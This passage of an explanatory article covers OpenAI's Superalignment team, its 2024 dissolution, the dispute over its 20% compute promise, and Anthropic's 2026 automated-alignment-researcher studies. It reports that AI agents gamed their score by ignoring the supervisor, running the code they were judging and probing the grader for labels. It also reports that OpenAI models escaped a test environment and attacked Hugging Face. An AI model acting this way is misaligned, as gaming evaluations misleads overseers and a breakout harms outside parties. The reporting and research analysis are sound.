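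Trying the methods on new tasks was a better test. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. The coding score was about double what the human-tuned methods achieved. The second-best method reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the coding results worse. The researchers retuned the settings for each task but did not change the methods.

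They also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's systems for training its commercial models. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the label-correcting method with a PGR of 0.78. It probably failed because, as in the 52% example, the untuned model's preferences were too weak to correct many labels. The researchers had tried only one simple way of asking for those preferences, so a better one might still work.

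The result matters because Burns and colleagues wrote in 2023 that if their findings never proved useful with current models, this would be evidence that they were on the wrong track. In this trial, a large gain on small models did not carry over to a commercial one, though one failure doesn't settle whether they were.

The agents also tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On math problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the supervisor. On coding tasks, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing their answer to a single test question and checking whether the PGR went up. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but this depended on their understanding the task well enough to recognize the tricks.

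The study is encouraging for the plan Leike and Sutskever announced in July 2023, to have AI do most alignment research, but it is narrow. Agents made fast progress on a problem that Anthropic says it chose because it has a single numerical score, which most alignment research lacks. Anthropic suggests that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge less clear-cut research. That makes the plan somewhat circular, because the agents would first have to find methods that work reliably outside the tasks used to develop them.

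A follow-up in August 2026 had broader success with problems that researchers can already measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner set Claude Opus 4.8 agents to work on ten faults in small models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. The agents' top method for each fault improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers, who, however, had no chance to revise their ideas after seeing results. The team found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs and excluded those runs.

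Chen and colleagues chose these faults partly because an objective test could show whether a fix worked, without a person having to judge it. They note that an automated researcher's errors could go unnoticed in research that people do have to judge. Supervising a superhuman model would involve a lot of that kind of judgement.

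## How the team was dissolved

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team on 5 July 2023 with a four-year goal. By 17 May 2024, a little over ten months later, both of the team's leaders had resigned and the company had broken it up.

### The resignations

The Information, a technology news site, reported in April 2024 that OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and Izmailov over alleged leaks. They were two of the three researchers Knight had interviewed four months earlier. Aschenbrenner disputed the charge in a podcast interview that June, saying the supposed leak was a brainstorming document about safety and security that he had sent to three outside researchers for comments.

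Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May. Fortune (2024) reported that Leike followed almost immediately with a post saying "I resigned". Leike published his reasons on Friday 17 May, which Kahn's article mistakenly gives as the date of his resignation. He wrote on X that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

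OpenAI confirmed to Wired the same day that the team no longer existed. Other research groups would absorb its work, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, would lead research on the risks of more powerful models. About 25 people were still on the team, according to Kahn, and the company told them they were being reassigned.

### Where the researchers went

Schulman left for Anthropic less than three months later, in August 2024. In February 2025 he moved to Thinking Machines, a startup Murati had founded after leaving OpenAI. Fortune (2024) also listed Burns, Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu among the researchers who had left by late August. Aschenbrenner, Izmailov, Leike and Sutskever had left too, so seven of the paper's twelve authors, including all three whom Wired had interviewed, were gone in under nine months.

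Several of them continued similar work elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic two weeks after he resigned, and Kirchner went there too. Both worked on its 2026 experiments with automated researchers. Izmailov later worked at Anthropic as well. Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays arguing that artificial general intelligence could plausibly arrive by 2027, and then started an investment firm of the same name.

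William Saunders, who had worked at OpenAI for three years, described the team to a Senate subcommittee in September 2024. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024), he said that the team's leaders and many of its most important researchers quit after a long struggle for resources. He also said that the team had to work out its methods as it went along, which he found terrifying given the stakes. His account agrees with Leike's, though both men had resigned because they had lost confidence in the company.

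### The 20% promise

OpenAI reviewed each team's computing budget every quarter. Between reviews, researchers could ask for extra capacity, which the company called "flex" compute. Half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that it never got close to the promised 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders routinely refused its flex requests. Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati and others helped make the decisions. One source said the team managed to publish the December paper, but the shortage held up its more ambitious ideas.

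Kahn's sources spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company, or both. OpenAI had required departing employees to sign agreements that allowed it to take back their shares if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision, that OpenAI had never enforced it, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". The agreements help explain why so few people spoke on the record. But the sources' anonymity makes it hard to judge how much of the company's budget they could see.

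It is also unclear exactly what OpenAI had promised. One of Kahn's sources said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the 20% over the four years, and gave three possible readings. The table shows each reading as a share of the July 2023 total.

| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 20% in all, spread evenly | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
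| 20% in all, mostly at the end | 1–2% | 1–2% | 1–2% | 14–17% |

OpenAI disbanded the team before the end of the first year. If the promise meant 20% every year, the company had clearly fallen short. If it meant 5% a year, whether the company fell short depends on how much the team received. If most of the computing power was to come at the end, OpenAI could have given the team very little and still been on schedule, because the fourth year did not begin until July 2026.

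The most specific figures come from Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's April 2026 New Yorker profile of Altman, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16*. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said it actually received between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power. A researcher on the team said most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. The researchers believed OpenAI was saving its better hardware for work that made money, but the company disputes this.

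The New Yorker's percentages are shares of OpenAI's total computing power, while OpenAI promised a share of what it had in July 2023. If, hypothetically, the total had doubled by early 2024, 2% of the new total would be 4% of the old one, not far short of 5% a year. The figures alone therefore don't prove that OpenAI had broken its promise by May 2024.

Murati's reported reaction is stronger evidence that OpenAI was not planning to deliver most of the computing power later. According to the New Yorker, when Leike complained to her about the shortage, she told him to stop pressing the point, saying the commitment had never been realistic. Leike told the magazine that the effort had been "a pretty effective retention tool".

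### OpenAI's response

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions, but it did reply to five senators who wrote to Altman in July 2024 about the company's safety practices. In their letter, which Senator Brian Schatz's office published, they asked what OpenAI was doing to meet the 20% commitment or, if it did not plan to meet it, what percentage it was devoting to safety research.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July that the company would keep its promise to devote 20% of its computing resources to safety-related research over several years, NDTV reported. He wrote that OpenAI had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company and not just one team. Altman posted much the same the next day. Neither said how much OpenAI had spent so far.

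The July 2023 announcement partly supports Kwon, because OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but also said that many other teams would contribute. However, OpenAI set the computing power aside for aligning superintelligence, which is much narrower than safety. Checking whether a current chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would count as safety work under Altman's wording but not under the original. Altman also left out that the 20% was a share of the computing power secured as of July 2023, so his version sounds more generous than the original promise.

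Kwon's explanation also doesn't account for the refusals. Even if other teams were entitled to part of the 20%, OpenAI had described this team as its main bet and then, by Kahn's account, repeatedly turned down its requests.

### Why the team ran short

Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the board crisis of November 2023. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough influence to win arguments over computing power, and he was no longer there to make them. Another source objected that the team had been short of computing power from the beginning, before Sutskever helped fire Altman.

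Both accounts could be true. Murati's reported remark suggests that OpenAI's leaders never planned around the 20%, which would explain an early shortage. Without an agreed figure or schedule, the team had to argue for its share every quarter, so losing its most influential member would have made the shortage worse.

Leike blamed the company's focus on products. This is plausible, because chips that serve customers or train the next commercial model are not available for research with no immediate use. The claim that the team got the oldest hardware fits this, but it comes from the team's side, and OpenAI denies favouring profitable work in this way.

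The Decoder discussed a different theory, that OpenAI's managers had come to see very advanced AI as further off and so cut the team's resources. It quoted Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI researcher, who argued that people who gather around a belief in an impending catastrophe become more and more extreme until their organisation sidelines them. But The Decoder pointed out that Schulman, whom OpenAI chose to replace Leike, thought artificial general intelligence could arrive soon. LeCun's description also doesn't fit the team's published work very well, since the December paper was open about its own weak results.

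Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's approach in a joint reply to Leike. They wanted "a very tight feedback loop, rigorous testing, careful consideration at every step" and said experience with real systems could guide later work. Kahn took this to mean much more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones.

There is a good case for learning from existing models. The Superalignment team accepted it, and its paper consisted almost entirely of experiments on such models. The disagreement was about which problems to study. When OpenAI tests a current model, its staff can usually recognise a bad result. The team was trying to prepare for models whose bad results people might not recognise, and more ordinary testing would not necessarily help with that.

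Breaking up a separate team can also have advantages. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, contrasted moving the researchers into the wider research group with keeping them "cloistered", but thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority. Researchers who sit beside the people training a model can influence it earlier. But they also have to compete with those people's deadlines, and after May 2024 OpenAI no longer had a team whose main job was to object.

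Altman gave a more personal explanation in the New Yorker in 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*, he said that his "vibes" were a poor match for much traditional AI safety work. This may explain why some researchers did not want to work for him, but it does not explain what happened with the computing power.

### Sutskever's company and his testimony

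Sutskever started a company called Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company had raised $7 billion, had offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv, and might be about to reveal its first product. A month earlier it had gained access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin computing platform, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026). This gave Sutskever his own supply of computing power, both for building superintelligence and for making it safe.

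On 11 May 2026, Sutskever testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that his old Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at the company "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*. He also said he had felt as if he had put his life into OpenAI and had not wanted it to be destroyed.

Sutskever had reasons to favour either side. He ran a competitor but owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion. His evidence supported Musk's claim that Altman was the wrong person to lead the company. The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reported his view that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI. But he also supported OpenAI's position that Musk had never negotiated special promises in return for his donations, and said the company needed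 far more money than donors could give.

The jury rejected Musk's lawsuit later that month. He had mainly claimed that Altman and Brockman broke commitments to him by building a profitable business, so the jury did not decide whether OpenAI had kept its promise to the Superalignment team.

### Who does the work now

OpenAI has reorganised its safety staff several times since 2024. Gizmodo listed the main departures. Miles Brundage, who led a team working on readiness for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024, and Andrea Vallone, who led safety research on mental health, left a year later. In February 2026 OpenAI disbanded its Mission Alignment team. The team's former leader, Joshua Achiam, resigned in July, and Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, announced his departure a few days later.

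Mission Alignment did a different job from Superalignment, although Gizmodo suggested it had been the successor and the name makes that sound likely. OpenAI created the team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission, and it had seven employees when it closed, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Data Phoenix added that the team explained the mission to staff and the public and checked that the company's operations were consistent with it. TechCrunch's early report, *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026), instead described a team that worked on keeping AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values", which sounds more like alignment research than the work Platformer described.

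Mia Glaese is the closest thing to a successor to Leike and Sutskever. She was already OpenAI's head of alignment, according to Gizmodo, when the company put her in charge of its safety teams in July 2026. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that her new title was vice president of research and safety. Saachi Jain took over from Heidecke, at first on an interim basis. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told Wired that OpenAI was training and releasing models much faster than before, which had made safety work harder to coordinate.

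The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophes. OpenAI denied this. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) found that the two accounts had much in common. In both, separate leaders were responsible for biological risks and for cybersecurity. OpenAI said they all reported to Jain.

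Events that summer partly supported both sides of the 2024 argument. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that its hacking abilities had reached a level the company considered critical. Altman and Brockman's testing was supposed to produce this kind of result. But OpenAI's models had already escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and The Next Web reported that the breakout had gone on for months before anyone noticed.

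Mowshowitz quotes Altman as then saying that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models, though Altman did not give a percentage. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by 30 November, Altman and Brockman were asking AI companies to agree to limit how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities and to require safeguards before each increase.
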